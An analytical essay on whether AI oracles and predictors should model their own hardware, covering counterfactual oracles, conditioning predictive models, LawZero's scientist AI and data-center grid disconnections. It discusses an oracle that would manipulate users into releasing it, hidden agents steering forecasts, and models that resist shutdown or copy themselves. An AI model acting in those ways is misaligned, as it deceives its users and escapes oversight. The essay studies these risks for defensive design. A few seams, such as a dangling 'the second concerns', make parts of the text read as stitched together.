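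In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) considered an oracle, an AI confined to answering questions. They assumed, pessimistically, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it earns its highest reward by escaping, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead its users to release it. Under these assumptions, the oracle will give that answer, however good the confinement is.

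If its users switched it off before anyone read the answer, it would have no motive to manipulate them, but it would also have no reason to answer well. Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is a lottery. With a small probability, an *erasure event* hides the answer from everyone, and an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only then do people read what it said. The reward is

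$$R' = I_E\cdot S(F,o)$$

where *I*_E is 1 if the erasure *E* happens and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question and *o* is the oracle's answer. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. One example is −(*F* − *o*)². The oracle can earn something only when nobody reads *o*, and in that case *o* cannot influence *F*. Its best answer is therefore the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer.

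One experiment tested a counterfactual oracle using a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a forecast, each company earns between 0 and 25. If people read the forecast, a company earns 70% of what it would have earned plus 60% of the forecast. The network learns to predict 6 for a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, but if people read that prediction, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on the forecasts that people read. For this company, a forecast of 10.5 would come true after people read it, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. A counterfactual oracle will not give that number, because it predicts what the company would earn if nobody read the forecast.

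The design limits what users can ask. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment after an erasure, or the automated system has no result to score the answer against. Users also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might predict this and forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

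Erasing the oracle's answer leaves its hardware in place. In every erased episode the processor has still run and drawn power, and the score depends on what happened afterwards. An oracle that forecasts the load on its regional grid would learn to include its own data center, because the measured load includes it. The counterfactual oracle is therefore not dualistic about its hardware, even though it reasons about a world that differs from the real one.

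In later versions, the world where no one reads the answer exists only in a model. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Tom Everitt and colleagues drew the design as a causal diagram with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the second. Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle whose answers are erased only in its "planning world", the model it uses to work out its answers. Users of such an oracle can read every answer. But an imagined erasure includes the hardware only if the model does, whereas a real erasure always involves it, even if the designer hasn't thought of it.

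### Worlds without predictors

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered how to get useful work out of a language model that only predicts. They described the model as forecasting what certain "cameras" would record, such as the text that would appear on the internet. The user stipulates some observations, and the model predicts what would come with them. Hubinger and colleagues advised users to go further than an erasure and stipulate a world without powerful AI predictors, because it is not enough for the predictor to ignore its own output.

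Hubinger and colleagues worry that a good predictor may notice it is continuing its own text, since a language model takes each piece of text it produces as input for the next. Whatever it writes next is then a correct prediction of what it would write, so nobody can guarantee anything about its behavior. They doubt that users can hide the source of the text from the predictor, because checking something is often easier than producing it. For example, anyone can check the two factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge, by multiplying them, but finding them is extremely hard. Real documents may contain similar things that a predictor can recognize but not fake.

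Another worry is that the model will predict what some other AI would write. When asked to write an essay on the future of AI and then name its author, GPT-3.5 named "an AI writer". The future may contain many powerful AIs, some with bad motives, and a predictor that treats one of them as the likely author of a text will imitate it. Making the predictor ignore its own answer does not stop other AIs from affecting its predictions. If a copy of it elsewhere receives the same question, people will read the copy's answer, which is Armstrong and O'Rourke's problem of the second oracle on a larger scale.

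Stipulating a world without powerful predictors also removes the data center that runs the model. But such a world is very unlikely given the model's training data, because a predictor trained on much of the internet has processed a great deal of text about AI, including some that AI wrote. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model may treat a sufficiently unlikely observation as a prompt that someone made up, or a video that breaks the laws of physics as an animated film. If a user stipulates that someone solves the alignment problem today, the model may predict a world in which a hostile superintelligence has tricked everyone into thinking so.

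The same thing can happen when users stipulate that a particular data center does not exist. Suppose a predictor has read many news reports about the data center, and gives a probability of one in a million that the reporters all made an honest mistake and nine in a million that somebody faked the reports. Once it accepts that the data center does not exist, it must give fraud a probability of 90%. Its forecast of next week's weather will be no worse, but its forecast of the owner's share price will be based mostly on the assumption that the reports were faked. For implausible stipulations, Hubinger and colleagues suggest removing the contradicting information from the training data. This works only if the model doesn't learn to predict what was removed.

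### "Does not exist" or "does not affect"

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) proposed the scientist AI, which has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that explain the data, and a neural network called an inference machine gives the probability of an answer to a question. It keeps no memory from one question to the next, as a precaution against hidden goals.

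Bengio and colleagues still take seriously the possibility that the system might come to behave like an agent. A system that maximized its long-run accuracy could benefit from making the world more predictable. Even one that only tried to be right might have to choose among several forecasts, each of which would come true if people read it, and its choice would then affect the world. To avoid this, they suggest asking about an imagined setting where the system "either does not exist or does not affect the rest of the world".

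The two halves of that phrase have different consequences for the hardware. If the system does not exist, neither do its chips or its demand for electricity. The user would then have to decide what would occupy the building instead, since another tenant might use just as much power. If the system exists but does not affect the rest of the world, the phrase could mean that the machine draws no current and gives off no heat, which no real machine can do. It could also mean only that the answers have no effect, in which case the data center still draws its usual power.

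Bengio and colleagues' fuller explanation mostly supports this last reading. They describe asking for the probability of an event on the assumption that the system's *output* has no influence on reality, for example because someone deletes it immediately or because people have fixed a mitigating action in advance. Deleting the output is Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasure, which leaves the machine running.

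Bengio and colleagues also give two pieces of advice about wording the question. The first is to leave out any reference to the AI, since a hidden agent could use such clues to work out its situation. The correct answer may still depend on an AI that the question doesn't mention, as it could for a question about tomorrow's grid load. The second is that, where a reference is unavoidable, the question should state that the AI is "sandboxed or otherwise disconnected from the environment". Taken literally, this would mean the AI has no power supply, but Bengio and colleagues explain it as having no direct impact.

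The second concerns the design of experiments, since a system might propose one that tampers with its own sources of information. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues would "model the AI's computations as external to the hypothetical world". This is the separation in Hutter's diagram. The simulated world could still contain a building full of chips, but no theory of that world could place the system's reasoning there.

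The 2025 text therefore supports keeping the hardware in the world model for ordinary questions and removing the computation from it when the system plans experiments. Nonexistence appears in the executive summary, but the section on preventing agency does not develop it. The reasons Bengio and colleagues give there concern self-fulfilling answers, tampering with code or rewards, and clues that a hidden agent could use. None of these seems to require leaving the machine's electricity consumption out of the world model.

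### Premises that the data rule out

Bengio and colleagues attach a warning to all such stipulations. The probability of an answer *Y*, given a premise *X* and the data *D*, is a ratio:

$$P(Y\mid X,D)=\frac{P(Y,X,D)}{P(X,D)}$$

If the premise contradicts the data, the numerator and denominator of the conditional probability are both 0. Any number then satisfies the definition, much as any conclusion follows from a contradiction in logic. Training could not correct the system, because every answer would count as right. Bengio and colleagues fear that a hidden agent inside the system could use this freedom to steer its users.

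Suppose the data include, as established fact, electricity meter readings from the system's own data center. A user asks how likely a certain chemical plant is to leak, given that this data center never existed. The premise contradicts the data, so 1% and 99% are equally valid answers, even though the premise has nothing to do with the plant.

If the data prove that the machine exists, the probability given "does not exist" is therefore undefined. If they only make its existence very likely, the probability is defined but describes a strange world, such as the one with the faked news reports. "Someone will delete this answer" is a much milder premise, because it concerns a future event, which the data cannot contradict, and requires no improbable story about the past.

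Bengio and colleagues' remedy is to keep the premises consistent. They also add a second instance of the scientist AI, which judges whether showing the first one's answer to people would cause harm. The second instance does not change the answer, but it has to estimate the answer's influence, so it cannot assume there is none. Even the 2025 design therefore had one component whose model had to include the system's real effects.

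### The answer returns to the world

LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025 to build the scientist AI, put those effects at the center of the design in 2026. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from March, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a good estimator must understand the consequences of its own estimates, because ignoring them "risks systematic error". But an estimator that takes them into account may have an incentive to choose the estimates that bring about a convenient world. The warning is about estimates that people act on and does not mention heat or electricity.

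Their solution is to ask, during training, only what would happen if the system output a given number, and to repeat this for many numbers. For Armstrong and O'Rourke's company, a forecast of 0 leads to a profit of 4.2, a forecast of 5 leads to 7.2, and a forecast of 10.5 leads to 10.5. The estimator learns how profit depends on the forecast and gains nothing by preferring one forecast to another. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem.

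Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formalized the design mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In the version of 14 July 2026, they note that the Predictor, the component that returns probabilities, is "itself a part of the world". They refer to *Embedded Agency* and the Google team's 2025 work on embedded prediction for the difficulties this raises.

The construction starts with a set of statements that are each true or false. For every question that can be formed from them, it adds statements about the probability the system releases in reply, one for each binary digit of that probability. These new statements allow new questions, further statements describe the answers released to those questions, and so on without end. The system's published answers are therefore events in the world it models, with causes and effects like any others.

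The model treats a release as an intervention, written do(·), which sets a variable to a value without changing what came before it. If you learn that the weather service has forecast a storm, a storm becomes more likely. If you hack its website and post a storm warning, the weather stays the same, though people may cancel their picnics. In the same way, setting the released answer to *q* changes the Predictor's probabilities only for later events. Before releasing *q* as the probability of *y* in context *x*, the system should check that

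$$q=Q\big(y\mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y\mid x)=q)\big)$$

Here *Q* is the Predictor's estimate and *Q̃* is the released answer. The equation requires the released answer to match the Predictor's estimate even after the Predictor accounts for the effects of releasing it. For the company, this gives a forecast of 10.5, whereas the 2017 oracle would have given 6.

The equation can have several solutions or none. Suppose drivers crowd onto a road when the forecast probability of a jam is below one half, making the real probability 0.9, and stay away otherwise, making it 0.1. Then no forecast is correct once it is released. In such cases the Scaffold, the ordinary program code around the Predictor, must choose the forecast by explicit criteria that people can audit. If there is no solution, it can release a number that comes close to satisfying the equation.

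### Consequence invariance

The 2026 work relies on training, rather than on the questions themselves as in 2025, to keep the system from steering the world. Under what Fornasiere and colleagues call consequence invariance, no training signal may carry information about the effects of the system's estimates. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and is rewarded for the results. Bengio and colleagues extend the ban to every step at which someone selects among Predictors, including the choice of which saved copy from a training run to use.

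They also define the property as a symmetry. Take all the possible worlds and rearrange their futures, leaving the past alone and keeping every prior probability the same. If σ is such a rearrangement, a Predictor is consequence-invariant when

$$Q(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid\sigma x)$$

for every σ and every question. A Predictor that cares which of two equally probable futures comes about would violate this, because exchanging the futures would change its answers.

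Bengio and colleagues illustrate consequence invariance with a point that moves one step left or right along a line. The Predictor forecasts the chance of a step to the right, and any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the actual chance. A Predictor with the hidden goal of getting the point to +3 would forecast 3/4 at every position to the left of +3, including −2 and +2. But because the line is symmetric about 0, a consequence-invariant Predictor's forecasts at −2 and +2 must add up to 1. Two forecasts of 3/4 add up to 1.5, which reveals the goal. Bengio and colleagues note that the test can miss a Predictor with the goal of getting the point to 0, because its forecasts of 3/4 at −2 and 1/4 at +2 add up to 1.

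Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian answer has the symmetry. A real Predictor makes lopsided errors, so they require only that training treat a Predictor and its rearranged version alike. They admit that this requirement is strong and hard to verify by looking at answers, and that its exact relation to the ban on training signals still needs work. Their main theorem caps the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor at *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones at any given level of error, and *C* is the factor by which training can increase such a share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. Nobody can compute either number directly, and they argue from consequence invariance that *C* is small.

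Consequence invariance restricts how training selects a Predictor, but not what the Predictor may know. Bengio and colleagues say it may learn to forecast the harm its own answers would do. By implication, it may also learn to forecast a fire in its own data center. The 2025 proposal dealt with the incentive to steer by removing something from the modeled world, while the 2026 design tries to deal with it without removing anything.

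### What the guardrail compares

A guardrail estimates the harm that an answer or action would do and blocks it above a threshold. In the 2026 design the Predictor itself supplies the estimate. For a harmful event *H*, a context *c* and a proposed answer *q*, the system computes

$$\Delta=\Big[\operatorname{logit}Q\big(H\mid c,\mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q}=q)\big)-\operatorname{logit}Q\big(H\mid c,\mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q}=\text{none})\big)\Big]_{+}$$

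where "none" means that it releases no answer to this question. The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and the plus sign replaces negative values with 0. If releasing the answer raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, Δ is about 0.70. If it raises the probability from 50% to 51%, Δ is only 0.04. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would withhold the first answer and release the second.

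The machine is on in both terms of the subtraction. It has computed an answer, and the terms differ only in whether anyone receives it. Suppose running the data center on a hot day raises the risk of a blackout from 1% to 1.5%. The risk is 1.5% whether or not the answer is released, so Δ is 0. Bengio and colleagues say they measure only what releasing an answer adds compared with withholding it, and that cases in which withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis. Their measure for a whole deployment compares the system with one that runs but never answers, much like Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle after an erasure. They do not discuss a comparison with a machine that was never switched on.

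### The missing data center

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper does not cover the chips, data center or power supply on which the Predictor would run. Its introduction mentions that some current models resist shutdown, and a later example of harm describes a system that makes it harder for people to inspect, retrain or switch it off, perhaps by copying itself to an outside server. The paper does not mention a power cut that stops the Predictor in the middle of a question, and its symbol for "no prediction" stands for a decision to withhold an answer.

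Details of LawZero's hardware are becoming public. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, from September 2026, reports that part of the money, in Canadian dollars, will pay for dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with the data center companies Hypertec and 5C. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, still describes the scientist AI as a system being built to serve as a guardrail for other systems.

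A Predictor trained on such reports would have some information about its own machines. How much would depend on a step LawZero calls contextualization, which turns most text into records of who said what. BetaKit's article would enter the data as the fact that BetaKit reported the plan, and the Predictor would have to infer whether the plan is real. Stipulating that LawZero has no computers in Canada would then be odd but would not contradict the data, so the probability would be defined. Readings from a meter in the building would enter as facts, which the same stipulation could contradict. The 2026 design does not remove this problem, because Bengio and colleagues guarantee a unique answer only when the premise and the data together have a probability above zero.

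The Predictor also trains on a fixed set of data, so if LawZero later moves it to new machines, it will have no information about them unless the Scaffold includes the facts in a question's context. The 2026 design permits this, whereas the 2025 advice was to leave out references to the AI.

The 2026 design requires every future event in the model to follow the same causal mechanism as some past event. This bears on the old worry that a reasoner will exempt its own computer from the fate of others. A future failure of the Predictor's own power supply would naturally share a mechanism with the recorded failures of other power supplies. But its machine's continued operation could also follow the mechanism behind that machine's unbroken record so far, so the requirement does not rule out the exemption. As in the dispute over AIXI, whether the Predictor exempts its machine depends on how much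 weight the prior gives to the longer hypothesis that includes the exemption.

The formalism can represent the hardware. "The data center lost power at noon" is either true or false, and a causal model could make it a cause of what the system releases. But the guardrail's calculation would not use that connection, because it sets the released answer by intervention, which cuts the answer off from anything that might have happened to the machine. The released answer is therefore treated like an action in AIXI's formula, which comes from outside the modeled world and always arrives intact. The computation that produces the answer is a function from questions to numbers and has no location in the modeled world. A lasting fault in the chips could count as a different function with its own risk, but the definitions cannot represent a single bit flip while one answer is being computed.

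## Which events a model without its own hardware gets wrong

A forecaster that leaves its own data center out of its world model will still answer most questions correctly, because the building has no influence on the shape of a protein or the date of the next eclipse. Errors arise in questions about things the hardware affects, such as the regional electricity supply, and about things that affect the hardware, such as a fire. Which of these questions go wrong depends on how the model omits the hardware. It can do so in at least three ways:

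- (a) The model assumes that the center does not exist. The rest of the region is there, but the building, its chips and its demand for power are missing. This is the literal reading of "does not exist" in Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal.
- (b) The center's effects are in the data, but the model credits them to other causes. It has the right total for the region's electricity use and explains all of it by homes, shops and factories.
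- (c) The model includes the center as an ordinary building, with its size, wiring and demand for power. It lacks only the fact that this building computes the model's own answers.

Hutter's original AIXI can get as far as (c). It can model the computer it runs on, but not as the source of its actions.

### One grid, three models

Imagine a region where the daily peak of ordinary electricity demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 9,000 megawatts (MW) and a standard deviation of 300. Power plants can supply 10,000 MW. A question-answering system runs in a data center in the region that draws a steady 900 MW, and the grid operator asks it for the chance that tomorrow's peak will exceed the supply. Total demand has a mean of 9,900, so the right answer is

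$$P\left(Z>\frac{10{,}000-9{,}900}{300}\right)=P(Z>0.33)\approx 37\%$$

where *Z* is a standard normal variable. A model that assumes the center away puts the mean at 9,000. The shortfall is then 3.33 standard deviations off instead of 0.33, and the answer is about 0.04%. The operator would expect one shortfall in about 2,300 days and get more than one every three days.

The center accounts for only 9% of total demand, but leaving it out changes the estimated risk by a factor of about 860, because a shortfall lies in the tail of the distribution. Omitting a smaller center would cause a much smaller error. With a 9 MW center, the true chance of a shortfall would be 0.048%, and a model without the center would estimate 0.043%.

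The three models differ more clearly when the center's own state changes. The table gives the chance of a shortfall on three kinds of day, assuming the center ran at 900 MW on every day in the model's data.

| State of the center | True chance | (a) Center assumed not to exist | (b) Load credited to other causes | (c) Center modeled as an ordinary building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running at 900 MW | 37% | 0.04% | 37% | 37% |
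| Switched off for the day | 0.04% | 0.04% | 37% | 0.04% |
| Expanded to 1,800 MW | 99.6% | 0.04% | 37% | 99.6% |

The model that attributes the load to other causes predicts as well as the best one until the center changes. It can also pass a calibration test, which checks whether events given a probability of 35% happen 35% of the time. Suppose the center is off on one random day in 20, and the data include those days. The model will learn that shortfalls occur on about 35% of days and will forecast 35% every evening. Over several years, the frequency of shortfalls will match the forecast, but the actual risk is 37% on days when the center is on and close to zero on days when it is off.

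The model that represents the center as an ordinary building gets every figure in the table right, but it makes mistakes about its own answers. Suppose a hospital consults the system every evening, the grid has a 1% chance of failing tomorrow, and the model has learned from the record of other online services that an answer fails to arrive on 1% of days. If the model treats these failures as unrelated, it will estimate a 0.01% chance that the hospital loses both power and forecast on the same day. If the center has no backup power, the true chance is nearly 1%. If backup power carries the center through nine out of ten grid failures, the chance is about 0.1%, still ten times the model's estimate.

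The same gap can produce a small error about the outside world. Suppose that after a storm, the model gives a 60% chance that a power line feeding both the data center and the hospital survived. If the center has no backup power, the system could not be answering unless the line had survived, so the right answer is 100%. If backup works in 90% of line failures, the right answer is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9), or 62.5%. The better the backup, the weaker the evidence that the line survived just because the system is running, and large data centers have good backup.

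Part of this is easy to repair. A news report or a log of past failures could supply the ordinary fact that the hospital's forecasts come from a particular building, and LawZero's 2026 design already treats released answers as events in the modeled world. With both in place, the model lacks only the step from "that building computes those answers" to "I am running there now".

### What data can correct

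A model that starts without the data center may not stay that way if it sees the region's meter readings. On a typical day, a reading near 9,900 MW favors a mean of 9,900 over a mean of 9,000 by a factor of about 90. Even if the model starts with odds of a million to one against the higher figure, four such days are enough to make the higher figure more likely. The model will then have the right total, but if it isn't allowed to consider the data center, it will attribute the extra 900 MW to homes or factories, which turns version (a) into version (b).

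The assumption that the center does not exist therefore survives only in a model that sees no readings, or in answers to a question that stipulates it. Repeating the stipulation in every question preserves the error however much data the model has. (Where the readings prove that the center exists, the probability is undefined, as Bengio and colleagues warned.)

Data can also move a model from (b) to (c), but they have to be more detailed. If a center always runs, daily peaks do not distinguish its 900 MW of computing from 900 MW of air conditioning. A second-by-second record of a fault that cuts off the whole load at once does, because thousands of households do not switch off together. From such a record, a flexible model would infer one large customer with unusual equipment, which is the center, even if the model does not label it as one. How soon this happens depends on how often such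 faults occur and whether anyone records them.

### The slope absorbs the missing load

Forecasters usually predict electricity demand from the temperature. Let *L* be the total load, *T* the temperature and *H* the draw of the system's own hardware. Ordinary demand rises with temperature at rate *b*, and the center's own draw rises at rate *d* because its cooling works harder on hot days:

$$L=\alpha+bT+H+\varepsilon,\qquad H=\beta+dT+\eta$$

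Here α and β are constants, and ε and η are random variations that have nothing to do with the temperature. A model that leaves out *H* fits a straight line to *L* and *T*. Substituting the second equation into the first shows which line it will find:

$$L=(\alpha+\beta)+(b+d)\,T+(\varepsilon+\eta)$$

The fitted slope is *b* + *d*, but a degree of warming adds only *b* to the region's ordinary demand. Statisticians call the extra *d* omitted-variable bias. The constant β goes into the intercept, and η makes demand look noisier than it is.

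In the invented region, suppose ordinary demand is 8,500 MW at 25°C and rises by 100 MW per degree, while the center draws 850 MW at 25°C and 10 MW more per degree. At 30°C these are the 9,000 and 900 MW of the example. The fitted line is 9,350 MW at 25°C and rises by 110 MW per degree, so it predicts 9,900 MW at 30°C and 10,450 MW at 35°C. Both predictions are correct if the center is running, but if it is off they are too high by what it would have drawn, 900 MW at 30°C and 950 MW at 35°C.

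The slope would also be too high for a neighboring region with the same homes and no data center. Demand there would rise by 100 MW for each degree, but the model would predict 110 MW. The error is modest because the data center's computing load hardly depends on the weather.

The bias can also be negative. If the grid operator asks the center to cut its draw on hot days, *d* may be −40, and the fitted slope will be 60. The model will then underestimate how much household demand rises in hot weather. In the first heat wave when the center does not cut back, the model will predict far too little demand.

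### Forecasting an event and forecasting an intervention

The biased slope does no harm as long as the model only predicts what will happen next under the conditions that produced its data, because those predictions don't depend on whether homes or chips cause the load. The cause matters when someone asks what would happen if they changed something.

Suppose the model attributes the center's 900 MW to a steelworks that really uses 100 MW. The model gave the operator a good forecast that morning, but now the operator asks whether closing the steelworks for the day would prevent a shortfall. The model subtracts 1,000 MW and predicts that the risk would fall from 37% to about 0.01%. In reality, demand would fall by only 100 MW and the risk would still be 25%.

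A model that includes the center can also get the answer wrong. Suppose operators switch the center off only when they expect extreme ordinary demand, about 9,950 MW. A shortfall still occurs on 43% of those days, against 37% of normal days with the center running. A model that treated this difference as the effect of switching the center off would advise keeping it on. But keeping it on during those high-demand days would have raised the risk to 99.8%. To get this right, the model also needs to represent why the center was off.

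Probability theory distinguishes the two questions with the do(·) notation, which LawZero's design uses for released answers. *P*(shortfall | off) is the frequency of shortfalls on days when the center happens to be off, here 43%. *P*(shortfall | do(off)) is the risk if someone switches it off regardless of the day, which is 0.04% on an ordinary day. Guardrails and planners need the second probability, but accuracy on past data tests only the first.

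### Data centers that left the grid

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line in Virginia. Automatic switches kept trying to restore the line, which produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. The line's protection cleared each one within 66 milliseconds, as it should. During the same minute and a half, about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centers. No utility equipment had disconnected them, and the operators had not anticipated the loss.

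In January 2025, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops the mandatory standards for the grid, explained the loss in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Many of the centers used a control scheme that counts voltage dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, it moves the center to backup power, where it stays until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load then left the grid and did not return for hours. The surplus of generation pushed the frequency up to 60.047 hertz, and the voltage rose to 7% above normal before operators brought it down. NERC judged that neither had reached a dangerous level, but noted that planners had historically prepared for large losses of generation and not for simultaneous losses of load on this scale.

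A model that attributed those 1,500 MW to homes and shops could have forecast the evening's demand correctly until the third dip. It would have had no reason to expect the drop, since homes do not disconnect after a set number of voltage dips. A model that included the data centers as ordinary buildings could have predicted the drop, but only if it also had their protection settings. Those settings belonged to the customers, and the operators evidently had not taken them into account.

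Better logs at the data centers might not have helped. The trade magazine POWER pointed out in August 2026 that a data center's own event log does not show the effects of a mass disconnection on the grid as a problem. The log shows that the backup worked and the computing continued. A system trained on its own building's records would therefore learn that the transfer to backup power succeeded, but not that it disturbed the grid.

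Virginia's grid lost about 1,500 MW of load in the same way on 17 February 2025. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, described a much larger loss on 22 July 2026. At 7:56 a.m. a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service, and data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to their own generators. This raised the grid's voltage, which caused a second group of data centers to drop another 1,099 MW. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. (The two drops add up to slightly more, perhaps because some load had come back in between.) Operators restored the balance within nine minutes; the rules allow 30. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said that the fault was an ordinary one and that the data centers should have stayed connected.

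The second wave is harder to predict. Each center's protection reacted to a voltage that other centers had just changed, so a forecaster needs to know each center's settings and how the centers affect one another. If the model leaves out one center, it underestimates the rise in voltage and may miss the wave.

These events show that a large block of computing load can leave the grid without warning, as some oil and gas loads have also done. They are weaker evidence about the effect of leaving out one system's own hardware. A forecaster that left out its own 900 MW but modeled the other centers correctly would still have predicted about three quarters of the July 2026 loss. The error becomes serious where one center dominates its area or, as in the invented region, where the margin is so thin that 900 MW decides the outcome.

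Grid planners have made an error similar to the misattributed load. NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), a set of papers for the board's April meeting, reports numerous unexpected disconnections of computational load since 2022, in Texas and the eastern grid, and concludes that these losses "were not predicted through the current planning studies". The comparison with version (b) is loose, since planners knew that the data centers existed. But their studies got the total load about right without capturing how the data centers behave, so they missed the same kind of event.

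NERC's remedy is close to the one that follows from the analysis of version (b). On 4 May 2026 it issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert at its highest level. NERC asks planners to model computing load separately from other industrial load, and to model the computers and the cooling separately within each site. It also asks them to collect each site's protection settings, the voltage at which it reconnects, and how fast its demand can rise or fall. Owners of transmission lines are asked to install recorders that capture what a site does during a disturbance. A change of use, such as converting a cryptocurrency mine to AI training, should trigger a new study even if the building stays the same.

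The alert carries no penalties. NERC explained the urgency in NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), which reports that the reductions happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond. Binding rules are on their way:

- On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) found that computational loads had caused or contributed to multiple disturbances. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) orders NERC to file a first set of standards by 31 December.
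- In September, PJM (2026) proposed that large loads must stay connected through ordinary faults, after its operators had counted three measurable events in two years.
- A NERC draft paper, which Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* summarizes, names the phenomenon "customer-initiated load reduction" and recommends the rules that Texas recently adopted as a baseline for the continent.
- NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November, as Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reported.

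PJM expects NERC's first standards to leave out the requirement to stay connected, which should follow in 2027.

### How much load a system could be leaving out

The invented 900 MW is below the size of the largest real centers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the computing equipment at the three largest sites has a capacity of about 1,037 MW at Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, 946 MW at Colossus 2, and 824 MW at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

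These figures exclude cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's usual multiplier for companies like Amazon is 1.2, which would bring New Carlisle's total to roughly 1,240 MW. Epoch AI says about 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's equipment might need between 740 and 1,450 MW. These are also estimates of capacity, and a center does not always run at full power.

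Epoch AI expects New Carlisle to reach 1,925 MW in 2028 and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW. It also reports that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. New Carlisle's planned growth is close to the doubling in the table above, where a model that had learned only the old total was off by more than 60 percentage points.

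However, a system seldom has a data center to itself. Epoch AI notes that one facility may run many workloads at once. If the question-answering system uses 5 MW of a 900 MW building, the other 895 MW of load would exist without it, and it is unclear whether a premise such as "this system does not exist" should remove that load too. But a fire or a voltage dip affects the whole building.

Most regions are also larger than the invented one. PJM's Dominion zone, which includes northern Virginia, had a summer peak of 23,905 MW in 2025, according to Developments Today's *Virginia’s electricity growth is outpacing nearly every state*. A 1,240 MW center would be about 5% of that peak, and the July 2026 loss was about 16% of it.

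Data centers as a group use a much larger share. *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, for the Electric Power Research Institute) estimates that they use 4% to 5% of electricity in the United States and will use 9% to 17% by 2030. Virginia is the only state where they already use more than 20%, and their share there could reach 39% to 57% by 2030. The utility Dominion has requests from data centers for about 70,000 MW, nearly three times its record peak of 24,678 MW (JoJack, 2026, *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand*). Blanford and colleagues caution that announced projects are a poor guide to near-term peaks, and many of the data centers behind those requests may never be built.

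Assuming that no AI systems exist, as Hubinger and colleagues suggested for predictors in 2023, would therefore distort forecasts for such a state far more than assuming that only one is missing.

### Five events at the system's own data center

Besides grid failures, a system's hardware can be involved in fires and overheating. ServerNews' Russian report *Data-center fires and power failures have more than doubled since 2024* cites a public register that recorded eight incidents in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 so far in 2026. Part of the increase may come from closer press attention, since the register relies on public reports. Of the 93 incidents it held at the time, going back to 2010, 52 involved fire or overheating. Battery rooms or the equipment that switches a center to its batteries were involved in 22, so the backup that protects a center from grid failures is also a hazard.

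A fault can stop a center's cooling while its computers keep running. The center then has to shut down before it overheats, so the grid loses the load some time after the fault. After a review of cryptocurrency mines that dropped off the grid, PJM (2026) listed needed improvements, including better coordination of how cooling equipment rides through faults.

A planned shutdown is predictable, but its timing often depends on the grid. In October 2026, a federal emergency order allowed PJM to call on backup generators as a last resort before the highest level of grid emergency, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. A data center that runs on its own generators takes its load off the grid, so such orders would remove that load on the days when a shortfall is most likely. In the same month, FERC approved a PJM registry that lists the location of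 each load of 50 MW or more and its schedule for increasing demand. FERC rejected a plan that would have let new data centers connect without matching generation if they agreed to cut their use ahead of emergencies.

A chip recall would reduce the load for weeks while technicians replaced the machines. It would also cast doubt on answers the system had already given, since a manufacturer might recall chips for miscalculating.

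| Event at the system's data center | (a) Center assumed not to exist | (b) Load credited to other causes | (c) Center modeled as an ordinary building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Gives the fire no probability; underestimates regional demand until the fire, then gets it right | Misses the fire; overestimates demand afterwards | Can forecast the damage and the fall in demand, but expects its answers to continue |
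| Grid failure | Underestimates the risk of a shortfall (0.04% instead of 37%) | Right about shortfalls on ordinary days; misses the surplus of power when the center disconnects | Right about the grid; treats the loss of its own answers as unrelated |
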